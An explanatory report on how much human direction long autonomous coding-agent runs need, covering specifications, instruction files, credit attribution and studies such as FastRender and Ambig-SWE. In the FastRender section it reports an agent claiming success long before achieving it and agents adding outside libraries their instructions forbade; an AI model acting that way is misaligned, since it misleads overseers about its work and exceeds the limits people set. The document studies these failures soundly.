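# Human Direction in Long Autonomous Coding Runs: How Much Is Needed, How to Record It and What It Leaves to the Model

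## Where human direction enters an autonomous coding run

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Programmers first used coding agents for short jobs, such as completing a function or fixing a bug. Companies and research groups now leave them to work for hours, days or weeks on a single piece of software, and often announce the product as built "without human intervention". But people still decide what the agent should build, supply tests and tools, sometimes correct the agent during the run, and choose which attempt to make public. How much credit the model deserves depends on what those people did, and announcements seldom give enough detail to judge.

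### How a coding agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something such as a shell command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when a response contains no tool call.

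In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project. The model responds with a command that prints the current README, and the harness runs it and returns the text. With that text in the prompt, the model can request the edit, and it finishes by telling the user that the diagram is there. The user objects that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The objection starts a second turn, in which the harness sends the model the objection and the whole earlier exchange.

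The user typed two sentences, but the model received more than that. Before the first request, Codex adds general instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may touch, and any standing instructions from the user's files. All of this can affect the result, but a count of what the user typed during the work would not include it.

Every model also has a context window, which limits how much text it can process in one call. A session, meaning one conversation between harness and model, therefore cannot grow indefinitely, and Codex replaces a conversation that has become too long with a shorter substitute. A project that lasts for days has to keep its memory elsewhere, usually in a repository, which holds the project's files and a history of saved changes. Each saved change is called a commit and has a name, a time and a message.

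The harness in *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts the same model in three roles, one after another. A planner picks the next small improvement, a developer writes it, and a tester checks the program and files a report for the next planner. In one demonstration, the harness repeated this cycle more than 70 times over several days and produced a playable first-person shooter, with a commit to a public repository after each role finished. All of that counts as one run, which is a continuous attempt at a task from the first instruction to the stop, however many sessions and agents it contains.

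### Before, during and after the run

Much of the human work comes before a run starts, and few developers write it down. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recorded theirs in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. An open-world evaluation tests an agent on one or a few long real tasks, and the evaluators judge it by reading closely what happened. They tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's submission process. Before the run, they chose the task, the model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the harness (OpenClaw), configured a virtual Mac, and provided accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. They told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They also held two dry runs and fixed the faults they found. Setting up the environment took about eight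 person-hours, and the agent then took about 45 minutes to build and submit the app. The same setup would also serve for later apps.

Other projects start with much more existing material. When a Cloudflare engineer used an agent to rebuild Next.js, a widely used web framework, the target was already clearly defined and had test suites to check against. Kapoor and colleagues add that an existing build tool, Vite, provided much of the functionality. Specifications, existing code, tests and reference programs (existing correct programs against which people check the agent's output) all belong to this early stage.

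Human direction also enters through the harness. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes harnesses as attempts to make explicit what human developers bring from experience. If that is right, a harness is a human contribution, possibly a large one, even when nobody touches it during the run. Yan and colleagues tested three pairs of model and harness on three benchmarks, with and without the planning and testing cycle added. After three rounds, the cycle had raised scores by an average of 52%. Three rounds involve nine invocations of the agent, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the cycle's design.

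During the run, people nudge the agent, answer its questions, correct it or restart it. These acts differ a lot in what they contribute. *Position*, a paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues on the neglect of users in coding-agent research, describes a user who asks for a portfolio website. The agent asks whether the site should be dark or light, and the user chooses dark and minimal. When the agent asks which styling technology to use, the user picks one and adds that the code should be reusable. After a preview, the user sends the "About" page back for more work. Wang and colleagues use the term "control points" for the places where a person can redirect the work. Everything the user did in this example is steering, which is human input that changes what the agent does next.

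Restarting a crashed program counts as an intervention but decides nothing about the product. Kapoor and colleagues counted five interventions in the App Store run, only one of which made up for a failing of the agent. The agent could not find login details it had already received, so a team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then located a stored key and carried on. The other four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval before release and a crash of the harness.

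After the run, people choose among attempts, repair code and decide what to report. The choice among attempts is the easiest to overlook. If an agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success, and can publish that one and truthfully say that nobody intervened in it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success may show that a task is feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They recommend reporting success relative to the number of tries or the money spent.

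The phrase "no human intervention" usually covers only the middle stage. Yan and colleagues define autonomous development as work from high-level requirements "without further human guidance or intervention". The word "further" allows for human input beforehand, which for the shooter included tools for operating the game engine, acquiring and generating artwork, looking up references and testing. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten long evaluations and classed the human role as "setup-only" in five, including FastRender, a web browser that hundreds of agents wrote in a week. They classed it as "monitoring" in two more, including Anthropic's C compiler, and the other three involved closer collaboration or a mixture. These labels rest largely on what the experimenters chose to report.

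### Nobody typed, nobody wrote code, nobody decided

An announcement that a coding run was autonomous can mean that nobody typed anything during the run, that nobody wrote code, or that nobody made the design decisions. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Engineers can make many of a project's decisions without writing any of its code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that a team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product with "0 lines of manually-written code". Codex produced about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. The engineers worked almost entirely through prompts. They set priorities, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria and validated the results. They also imposed a rigid architecture, enforced by automatic checks, in which code in each part of the product could depend on other layers in only one direction.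 For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, presumably also through prompts, given the rule against writing any by hand.

This case also shows why a claim about human input needs to say whether it covers a single run or the whole project. Single Codex runs on the project often lasted more than six hours, frequently while the engineers slept. Nobody may well have typed during those overnight runs, but people did type over the course of the project, in which agents and engineers merged roughly 1,500 changes.

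*From specification to production*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a similar claim about an enterprise platform, with "Zero lines written by a human developer". It also quotes the messages people sent. Some required that the database not be publicly accessible and that only the company's office network be able to reach the website. Others reported faults, such as a login that failed with correct credentials. In these messages, people were making design decisions and testing the software.

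The shooter game from Yan and colleagues comes closer to supporting the claim that nobody typed during the run. The researchers still made design decisions, since they wrote the product requirements and decided that every round must both repair faults and add something new. The claim that nobody wrote code also needs a stated scope, because it can be true of the game's repository even if people wrote the harness.

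Design decisions still get settled when people don't specify them. If the user in Wang and colleagues' example had never mentioned a colour scheme, the website would still have had one, determined by the model's output. The claim that "nobody made the design decisions" is therefore rarely true or false of a whole project and has to be checked for each decision. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats autonomy as varying with the task and the working arrangement rather than as a fixed property of the agent.

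### Measuring what an input contributed

Every run starts with something people supplied, so "unaided" has to be defined relative to those inputs. The input package is everything people supplied to a run: the specification, agent instruction files (standing instructions that the agent reads from the repository), existing code, tests, reference programs, the harness and any later messages. Unaided work is what the model did with a stated input package and no further human input. A claim that an agent built something unaided is therefore incomplete unless it lists what was in the package.

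The natural way to find out what one item in the package contributed is to take it away and repeat the task. Researchers call this an ablation. If *P* is the whole package and *R* is the result it leads to, the contribution of input *x* is

$$C(x) = R(P) - R(P \text{ without } x)$$

Suppose an agent attempts the same programming task many times under four conditions, and checks that the agent never sees determine whether each attempt passes.

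| Inputs supplied (invented figures) | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Specification and tests | 80% |
| Specification only | 50% |
| Tests only | 60% |
| Neither | 20% |

When an agent has both the specification and the tests, removing the tests lowers its pass rate by 30 points, from 80% to 50%. Adding tests when the agent has neither input raises the pass rate by 40 points, from 20% to 60%. Adding the specification raises it by 20 points if the agent already has the tests and by 30 if it does not. Each input adds less when the other is present because the tests and the specification contain some of the same information. For the same reason, the drops from removing each input alone, 30 and 20 points, add up to 50, although both inputs together raise the pass rate by 60.

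One remedy is to average over the orders in which the inputs could have arrived. Tests add 40 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, so they get 35. The specification gets the average of 30 and 20, which is 25. Now the two add up to 60. This average is the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953. For a set *N* of *n* inputs, input *i* receives

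$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *v(S)* is the gain over the 20% starting rate when the agent has only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs arrive before *i*.

In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) set out four conditions that only this rule meets in full. The shares must add up to the whole. A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. Two contributors who always add the same amount get the same share. The credit for two results must equal the sum of the credits for each. Doron-Arad and Mossel find this last condition, additivity, harder to defend than the first two, because results may depend on one another. Without additivity, other rules also qualify. One divides the total equally among all contributors who make any difference,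 which would give the tests and the specification 30 points each.

A bigger choice is whether to count the model as a contributor. The calculation so far assumed a model was present and divided only the 60 points that the human inputs added, which gives a "human share" of 75% (60 of 80 points). But without a model the pass rate would be zero, whatever the specification contained. If the model is counted as a third contributor, the same formula gives it about 51.7 points, the tests 16.7 and the specification 11.7. The human share drops to 35%, although the agent and the pass rates are the same. A single percentage for the human part therefore reflects a convention at least as much as a finding, and the four pass rates are more informative than any share computed from them.

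The measured effect of an input also depends on whether the experimenter removes it or replaces it. An experimenter can delete a specification, but a run can't happen without a harness, so the harness has to be replaced with a plainer one, and that measures something different. *Agents that Matter* (2026) shows this difference in teams of agents on the PlanCraft benchmark. When the experimenters removed agents from centrally organised teams, a few agents received most of the credit, and the spread of credit scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. When they instead replaced the model behind an agent, the score was 0.93. The paper also tests a shortcut, which is to reason about how the team would have done without an agent instead of removing it. This generally overestimated how well the reduced team would do, so the missing agent looked less useful than it was. The study tested agents,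 not human inputs, but someone who guesses how a run would have gone without its tests could easily make the same mistake.

Testing which human inputs a long run needs is often too expensive, so people can only guess. Five inputs, each either included or left out, give 32 combinations. Anthropic's C compiler cost about $20,000 to produce, so trying each combination once would cost about $640,000, and a single attempt at each would not be enough to measure a pass rate.

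### Who relies on the answer

Some evaluators, such as Kapoor and colleagues, want to know the most an agent can achieve under favourable conditions, as an early warning of what may soon be common. Extensive human help is acceptable for that purpose, provided the record shows when, why and how people stepped in. Without such a record, the researchers note, headline results can overstate the agent's autonomy.

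AI developers rely on similar evidence when they set safety thresholds, the levels of capability at which they add safeguards. They need to consider what inputs someone misusing the model could put together, because subtracting the contribution of human preparation can make a model look safer than it is. Kapoor and colleagues' eight hours of setup are a real burden for an honest developer with one app, but a spammer would do the setup once and reuse it for every later submission.

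Lopopolo's team wrote none of its code by hand, but it started with three engineers and grew to seven. A buyer who planned for no engineers would badly understaff such a project. Lopopolo estimates that the team needed about a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. Codex can now carry a new feature on that project from a single prompt to the finished change, but Lopopolo cautions that this depends heavily on the repository's structure and tooling, and that others should not expect it without a similar investment.

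## Writing the specification: which decisions people make before the run

In a short session, a user who gives a vague instruction sees the result within minutes and can correct it. An agent that works alone for days gets no such correction, and it builds new code on top of what it has already written. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in agents, reports in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) that a slightly wrong assumption can become a completely incorrect solution by the end of a long task. Its long-running agents therefore now propose a plan and wait for approval before they start. When one agent wrote about ten thousand lines of code to control network access, a large test suite found very few faults, and most of the follow-up work concerned things the engineers had left out of their original request.

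People use the specification to state what the agent should build and under which constraints. It can be a sentence, a plan of many pages or a collection of published standards.

### A week-long run that nobody could steer

FastRender, the web browser that hundreds of agents wrote in a week, began in November 2025 as a side project of Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor. In an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin explained that he chose a browser because it is large and complex, public standards describe it closely, and anyone can see how well it works by looking at a rendered page. Once the project became official research, its purpose was to test a harness for many agents, with the browser as the task. Cursor never meant to compete with Chrome.

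In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting with a single agent, asking Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly telling it to "keep going". The model lost track of the work, reported success long before achieving it and got stuck on complicated details. Lin then tried several ways of running many agents together. When agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file, twenty did the work of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file.

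In the design Lin settled on, a root planner holds all of the user's instructions and assigns tasks but writes no code. When part of the job is large enough, the planner starts a subplanner for it, and that subplanner can start others. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository and returns a report to the planner that assigned the task.

The system ran continuously for about a week. It made about 10 million tool calls and, at its peak, about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that it produced over a million lines of code. At the busiest point, about 2,000 agents were active, roughly 300 on each machine. Lin told Willison that the team had already split the browser into several work streams, given each its own instructions and run each on a separate machine, so no planner had to work out those divisions.

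Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that agents had built a browser that "kind of works" while running for a week without human intervention (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Lin likewise told Willison that once the system has its instructions, "there's actually no way to steer it", and people can only stop it. Because the harness didn't allow steering, we can't infer from this run whether steering would have helped.

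The browser worked, with flaws. Willison (2026) tried it after Cursor added the missing build instructions, and described the results in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and Willison's blog were legible, but a huge plus icon appeared near Google's search button.

### Direction between runs

Lin's team could not correct a run, but it could study the logs, rewrite the instructions and start again. Lin reports that the early instructions focused on implementing web standards and fixing bugs. Phrases such as "spec implementation" set no priorities, so agents spent too much effort on rarely used features. The team had also taken for granted that the browser should be reasonably fast, and agents balanced speed against their other goals only after the team added explicit instructions and enforced time limits. Agents often failed to notice that some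 of the code leaked memory or locked up, as human developers would have, so the team gave them tools to manage each process's resources.

The design had two other problems. The first version of the browser, which did not support JavaScript, had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. Agents also used outside libraries, although their instructions called for a browser built from scratch. These included Taffy, which calculates page layout, and QuickJS, a JavaScript engine that one agent added as a stopgap because others were still writing the project's own. Lin told Willison that the instructions had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. The instructions for a later run set out a policy on libraries and listed the forbidden ones, which Lin says corrected the problem. The code for that run was also split into many self-contained packages. The repository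 was badly broken at first, but the agents got it close to working within a few days, and they spent far less time waiting for code to compile.

Lin's team made such corrections between runs, rather than during the work as a user would in an ordinary session. A count of interventions within any single run would therefore miss this human direction. Nobody intervened in the later run, but its list of forbidden libraries existed because people had watched an earlier run use them. Anyone describing how much human direction a run needed has to include the earlier runs from which people learned what to write in the specification.

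FastRender's official research phase lasted about three weeks, and its longest run took about a week. Lin does not give the number of runs or the text of each version of the instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much the final wording owed to earlier failures. Anyone publishing such a result could make this clear by including the first specification and what it produced. Some lessons, such as the need to state performance limits, would carry over to the next project without extra work, but a list of forbidden browser libraries would not.

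Lin blames the instructions for most of these faults and calls the unsuitable architecture "a failure of the initial specification". That is disputable, because a good engineer given the same instructions would probably have started with the features most websites use and asked whether JavaScript would be added later. If we credit the model with every success but blame the specification for every failure, we will overestimate the model.

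*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a developer who was annoyed by the publicity for FastRender and built a much smaller browser in three days, directing a single Codex agent throughout. Its 20,000 lines of code displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries, but relied on the operating system for images and text.

### How much a vague specification costs

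Lin changed the models, harness and instructions over the same period, so the effect of the instructions alone can't be determined from FastRender. Controlled experiments can isolate that effect by varying only the information the agent receives.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three settings, using 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. In the first, the agent got the full report. In the second, it got a vague summary, written by a language model, that left out the important details. In the third, it got the same summary but could question a simulated user who had the full report. Hidden tests checked whether the agent had solved the problem.

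Asking questions raised the number of solved problems by up to 74% over the vague summary alone, but it did not make up for everything the summary lacked. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest at using the answers, reached 54%. These figures overstate the agents' ability, because the prompt told them that the user was holding back details and that they had to ask.

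When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking optional, agents often went ahead without the missing information. Claude Sonnet 4, told to ask if anything was unclear, asked no questions about 44% of the vague summaries, and stronger encouragement reduced this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it. It sometimes filled the gap from memory. In one case it recalled the conventions for interpreting two-digit years and correctly guessed what the user wanted. A correct guess like this counts as unaided work unless the model had seen the solution in its training data, a possibility the researchers raise. The summaries left out more code and error messages than real users' vague reports usually do, so the experiment may exaggerate the harm from everyday vagueness.

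In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. They deleted one or two pieces of information from well-specified tasks and sorted these pieces into four kinds: the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) and the context. The table gives their results on 100 altered coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

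| Model | Full description | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked often and the only one that recovered what it had lost. The 100 altered tasks came from 75 originals, so the columns cover slightly different sets, and GPT-5.2's 91% does not mean that vague instructions work better than full ones. The size of the drop also depends on the researchers' choices, because they kept only tasks that their reference models could solve with full information and chose the mix of harmless and fatal deletions. The table is therefore better evidence that models differ than of how much a typical omission lowers performance.

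The kind of information missing from a specification also matters. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require many software tools, Pu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with full information. It solved about 92% without context, but only 37% to 42% when a goal, constraint or input was missing. Vague wording could do more harm than omitting a detail, because phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while an omission sometimes prompted them to ask.

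A sentence in the prompt about the user's availability can also change how many decisions the model makes by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 attempts when the prompt described a very busy user whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and 266 when the prompt described a user waiting to answer. The gain from asking was about 26 percentage points with the waiting user and 17 with the busy one.

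People could leave something out of the specification and supply it later. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the delay affects success. They removed information from 84 task variants and gave it back at fixed points, in more than 6,000 runs. On MCP-Atlas, agents that were missing part of the goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 40% of tasks, compared with 80% for agents with the full instructions. Supplying the missing part a tenth of the way through the run raised success to 78%. Supplying it 30% of the way through raised success only to 50%, and by 70% supplying it no longer helped. Information about inputs kept some of its value until about halfway.

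Constraints on coding tasks remained much more useful when given late. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents reached 56% without the constraint and 81% with it. They still reached 68% when they received it nine-tenths of the way through, perhaps because code is easy to revise. Overall, the results support putting the goal in the first version of the specification and suggest that some rules can wait. But the MCP-Atlas tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "a tenth of the way through" meant the first or second action, and the results don't establish a deadline at 10% of a week-long run.

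### What to settle and what to leave open

People can settle too much in a specification as well as too little. Each decision they make before the run may improve the result, but that decision can no longer be credited to the model.

**Goals and constraints.** A goal describes the result and leaves the method to the agent, while a constraint rules out certain methods. Lin found constraints more effective than reminders; for example, "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than telling agents to remember to finish. Lin also warns against long lists of things to do, because the model concentrates on the listed items and neglects the rest. Lin bases this advice on watching runs, not on a controlled comparison. Constraints can't replace goals, because an agent can't learn which features matter from a list of forbidden libraries.

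A rule set before the run can reduce the credit a model gets for decisions but increase the credit it gets for code. The conventions of *we (web engine)*, an experimental browser project that explores Claude's limits, forbid outside Rust libraries: "If you need functionality, build it." They also name the three parts of the program that may use "unsafe" code, for which the Rust compiler relaxes some of its checks. A model that follows these rules gets no credit for deciding to write its own layout code, because people made that decision, but it does get credit for writing the code, which it would not if it had used the layout library Taffy.

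**Scope in numbers.** Lin's planners tended to produce only a few tasks when asked to "generate many tasks", but were much more ambitious when asked to "generate 20-100 tasks". By giving a number, the writer shows how much work they have in mind, but also decides the size of the job, which the model would otherwise have judged for itself. If the number is too high, the agent may invent work to reach it.

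**Architecture.** Fixing the architecture in advance can prevent the dead end that FastRender's first version reached, and it can speed up the work, as the split into packages did. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI also imposed a strict architecture on its agents. But when people fix the architecture, the quality of the design is no longer evidence about the model. If they leave it open, they learn how well the model designs software, and it may do so badly. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, quotes Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, who called FastRender's code "a tangle of spaghetti" and said its design could never support a real web engine. Terzian supports using AI for such work but wants people involved at every level. Cursor later adopted a middle course in which the model proposes the design in a plan and waits for approval, and the person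 gets credit for whatever they changed or rejected.

**Published standards.** Lin's team put the official standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript into FastRender's repository, and comments in the agents' code refer to them. These standards settle more details than any engineer would have time to write out for a single run. The people who wrote them deserve credit for those decisions, and the model deserves credit for turning them into working code. But the standards don't specify which features most websites need, which is probably why "spec implementation" went so badly.

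Cursor later ran an experiment that relied even more heavily on a published document. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the company's old and new harnesses by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the agents got SQLite's 835-page manual but not its source code, tests, the program itself or internet access. Every configuration of the new harness passed the whole of a hidden test suite with millions of queries. Conflicts between agents' changes hampered the old harness.

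Both harnesses had the same manual, so the specification can't explain the difference. This qualifies Lin's earlier remark that the harness and the models matter "but the prompts matter more". The agents may also have drawn on more than the manual, since SQLite's source code has been public for decades and the models may well have seen it in training.

### One project at three levels of detail

Suppose someone wants a program for splitting expenses in a shared flat. The shortest specification is a single sentence:

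> Build a program that splits shared expenses between flatmates.

A medium version settles what the user will notice first:

> Build a command-line program that splits shared expenses between flatmates. The user enters who paid, how much, and which flatmates share the cost equally. Keep the data in a file on the user's computer. Print who owes whom. Use no outside libraries.

A long version adds these rules to the medium one:

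> Calculate in whole cents, and let the payer cover any leftover cents. Combine all debts so that the flat settles up in as few payments as possible. Never delete an entry; correct it with a second entry that cancels it. Store one entry per line, with the date, payer, amount and sharers. Keep the calculation separate from input and output.

The table shows who makes each decision.

| Decision | Short | Medium | Long |
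|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, website or phone app | Agent | People | People |
| Whether some flatmates can share a cost without the others | Agent | People | People |
| Where to keep the data | Agent | People | People |
| Whether to use outside libraries | Agent | People | People |
| Who bears a leftover cent | Agent | Agent | People |
| Whether to combine debts across the flat | Agent | Agent | People |
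| How the user corrects a mistake | Agent | Agent | People |
| How to lay out the data file | Agent | Agent | People |
| How to divide up the code | Agent | Agent | People |
| How to calculate the payments | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| What the commands and messages look like | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The agent makes all eleven decisions under the short specification, seven under the medium one and two under the long one. These totals don't measure the model's share of the work, because the decisions differ in importance. Finding the fewest payments, for example, is hard when the group is large, and even the long specification leaves the method to the agent.

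How much credit a model deserves for combining debts depends on whether the specification told it to. Suppose Ana pays €60 and Ben pays €30, and both costs are shared equally by all three flatmates, including Cleo. If they settle pair by pair, Ben pays Ana €10, and Cleo pays Ana €20 and Ben €10. If the program combines the debts, the only payment is €30 from Cleo to Ana. A model that combines debts when given the short or medium specification deserves credit for both the choice and the programming, but only for the programming when given the long one, which asks for it. If the first program settles pair by pair, and the user adds the sentence about combining debts and starts a new run, the idea came from the user, even if nobody intervenes in the second run.

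## Agent instruction files: what AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md change

While a specification describes one product, an agent instruction file holds advice that applies to every job in a repository, such as how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone. Many developers now keep one so that they don't have to repeat this advice. The file is usually named AGENTS.md, an open format that several coding agents support, or CLAUDE.md, which began as the format for Anthropic's Claude Code.

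### What the files contain and how an agent loads them

At the start of every session, the harness looks for the file and adds its text to the model's context, whether or not the text is relevant to the task. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) surveyed popular, active GitHub projects and found that the median length of a project's instructions was 818 words.

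Of the 22,854 projects in that survey, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an earlier count of 128,018 projects, found files that point to a coding agent in 10% of them. The two counts cover different projects and different files, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Many projects have both files, and the CLAUDE.md usually just points to AGENTS.md. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md directly on 18 September 2026.

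For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files and classified 332 of them by hand. About 76% explained how to test the program, 71% gave details such as coding style, and 68% described the architecture. Only about 15% covered security, and about as few covered performance. Lin's team at Cursor also failed to specify performance at first. The files vary a lot in size. One for a Python library used in biology has 21 lines, while another project's has 329 lines in 74 sections.

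### Who writes the files

Developers, models and other software all contribute text, often to the same file. Many coding agents have a command that inspects a repository and drafts the file. Zarzycki found signs of such a command in 15.8% of projects' instructions. The true share is probably higher, because some tools' drafts have no recognisable wording. People or agents had later edited 82% of all the instructions. Some frameworks also add text, such as the Next.js development server, which inserts a warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training.

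A person's name on a change doesn't show that the person wrote it, or even read it closely. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the project) that changed instruction files. About a third declared some use of AI, and any undeclared use would raise that share. More than 70% of the pull requests received no comment that evaluated the change to the instruction file. The true share is probably higher, since the sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. In 148 cases, AI had written or helped to write the change and was also its only reviewer.

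The files tend to grow. Of 100 later edits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues inspected, 66 added instructions and only 19 removed any. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of developers reported changing rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition. Such a rule carries human direction from one run into the next, as the rewritten instructions for Cursor's browser did.

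### Whether the files help agents solve problems

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without instruction files, using four combinations of harness and model. The projects in existing benchmarks rarely had instruction files, so the paper introduced a new benchmark, CTXBENCH, with 138 bug-fix and feature tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files.

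Each task started from a change the developers had already accepted. A language model wrote a detailed description of the problem and hidden tests for the solution. The researchers inspected all the tasks and, in 25 of them, removed tests that were too strict, such as those that required the exact wording of an error message.

The agents attempted every task once with no instruction file, once with a file that a model had generated using the harness's recommended command, and once with the developers' own file. The table shows how often their code passed all the tests.

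| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average (p = 0.21). If the files made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the gain is weak evidence that they help. Model-written files lowered the success rate by about 2 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.37). On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where the projects had no instruction files of their own, model-written files made almost no difference. The success rate was about 4 points higher with developers' files than with model-written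 ones (p = 0.038), which was the clearest result.

Model-written files also raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. The developers' files raised it by about 19%.

### Why agents followed the files and did no better

In Gloaguen and colleagues' logs, the agents seem to have followed the files, so ignored instructions probably don't explain the result. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and less than once in a hundred tasks when it didn't. Agents with instruction files also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which accounts for the extra cost.

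Many of the instructions the agents followed could not affect the score, because the hidden tests only check whether the program behaves correctly. Using the right package manager or following the house style doesn't raise the pass rate, though it may still matter to the project's developers.

The files also contained little that agents couldn't find elsewhere. Many included an overview of the code, but agents with an overview were no quicker to reach the files that needed changing. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the repositories' other documentation, model-written files did help, by 2.7% on average, and outperformed the developers' files. The measured value of one input depends on which others are present, as with the overlapping tests and specification in the earlier invented example.

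The instruction files had even less to add when the task descriptions were detailed. When the researchers rewrote SWE-bench's original problem reports in the same detailed style, GPT-5.2's success rate without any instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, a far larger gain than any from the instruction files. However, the model that rewrote the reports had seen the correct solutions and may have included some hints despite being told not to.

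It's also unclear how much the choice of rules matters. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* describes a study in which randomly chosen rules helped agents about as much as rules people had selected, and in which only prohibitions helped on their own. If that holds more widely, the gain from an instruction file does not always come from its author's judgement.

In everyday projects, agents seem to follow the files less evenly. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote programs to check individual instructions against 6,541 commits by coding agents. The agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. Thin data may exaggerate this split, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and could only score 0% or 100%. Compliance also doesn't prove that the file had any effect,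 since an agent can pick up a naming style from the existing code. For some clear instructions, such as "Run the linter", the finished code doesn't show whether the agent complied.

### Skill or missing knowledge

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with newer models and looked more closely at the failures. The experiment used 17 tasks from three Python repositories, with two of the tasks run only with Codex. Khatri repeated each task three times in each of three conditions, for 288 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent had no instruction file. In the second, the harness put the whole AGENTS.md into the prompt. In the third, the agent got notes arranged by topic and a hint to look things up as needed.

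| Context supplied | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Notes to look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Chance could easily produce differences as large as these. In two of the repositories, the notes were about 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md, so the last row reflects differences in the amount of text as well as in how it was delivered.

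Khatri then examined near-misses, in which the agent's code failed at most four hidden tests. In one, the agent built an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in design and implementation rather than knowledge of the repository. Khatri tested this by repeating two of the near-miss tasks with both agents under all three conditions. The real AGENTS.md never turned a failing task into a passing one. On the token task, Claude Code passed two of three attempts with no file, one with the file and none with the notes.

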